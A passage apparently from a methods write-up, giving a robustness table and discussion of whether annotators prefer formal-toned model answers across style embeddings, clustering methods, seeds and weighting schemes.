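| Main run | 38,000 | 88% | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.24) | – |
| Four other seeds | 37,600–38,500 | 86–89% | 0.18 to 0.21 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Two other style embeddings | 35,900–36,400 | 84–85% | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Ward's method | 37,000 | 87% | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.82 |
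| 10 clusters | 33,500 | 83% | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) | 0.77 |
| 40 and 80 clusters | 41,000–43,000 | 89–90% | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.75–0.81 |
| All 72 combinations with comparison weighting | 30,800–43,100 | 79–90% | 0.12 to 0.22 | 0.58–0.93 |
| Cluster weighting | 38,000 | 88% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) | 0.52 |
| Ordinary embedding | 10,500 | 60% | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) | 0.09 |
| Random clusters | 47,000 | 57% | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 |

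With comparison weighting, formal answers lead under every combination of style embedding, algorithm, seed and number of clusters. The lead is smaller with 10 clusters, but those clusters also separate answers by tone less well, which is enough to explain the difference. Results from the ordinary embedding aren't evidence against the claim, because its clusters separate answers by tone barely better than random ones.

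Cluster weighting is the exception. The analyst can report that annotators preferred formal answers by about 55% to 45% in the mix of answers these models wrote. The data don't show whether annotators would still prefer them if every kind of answer were equally common.
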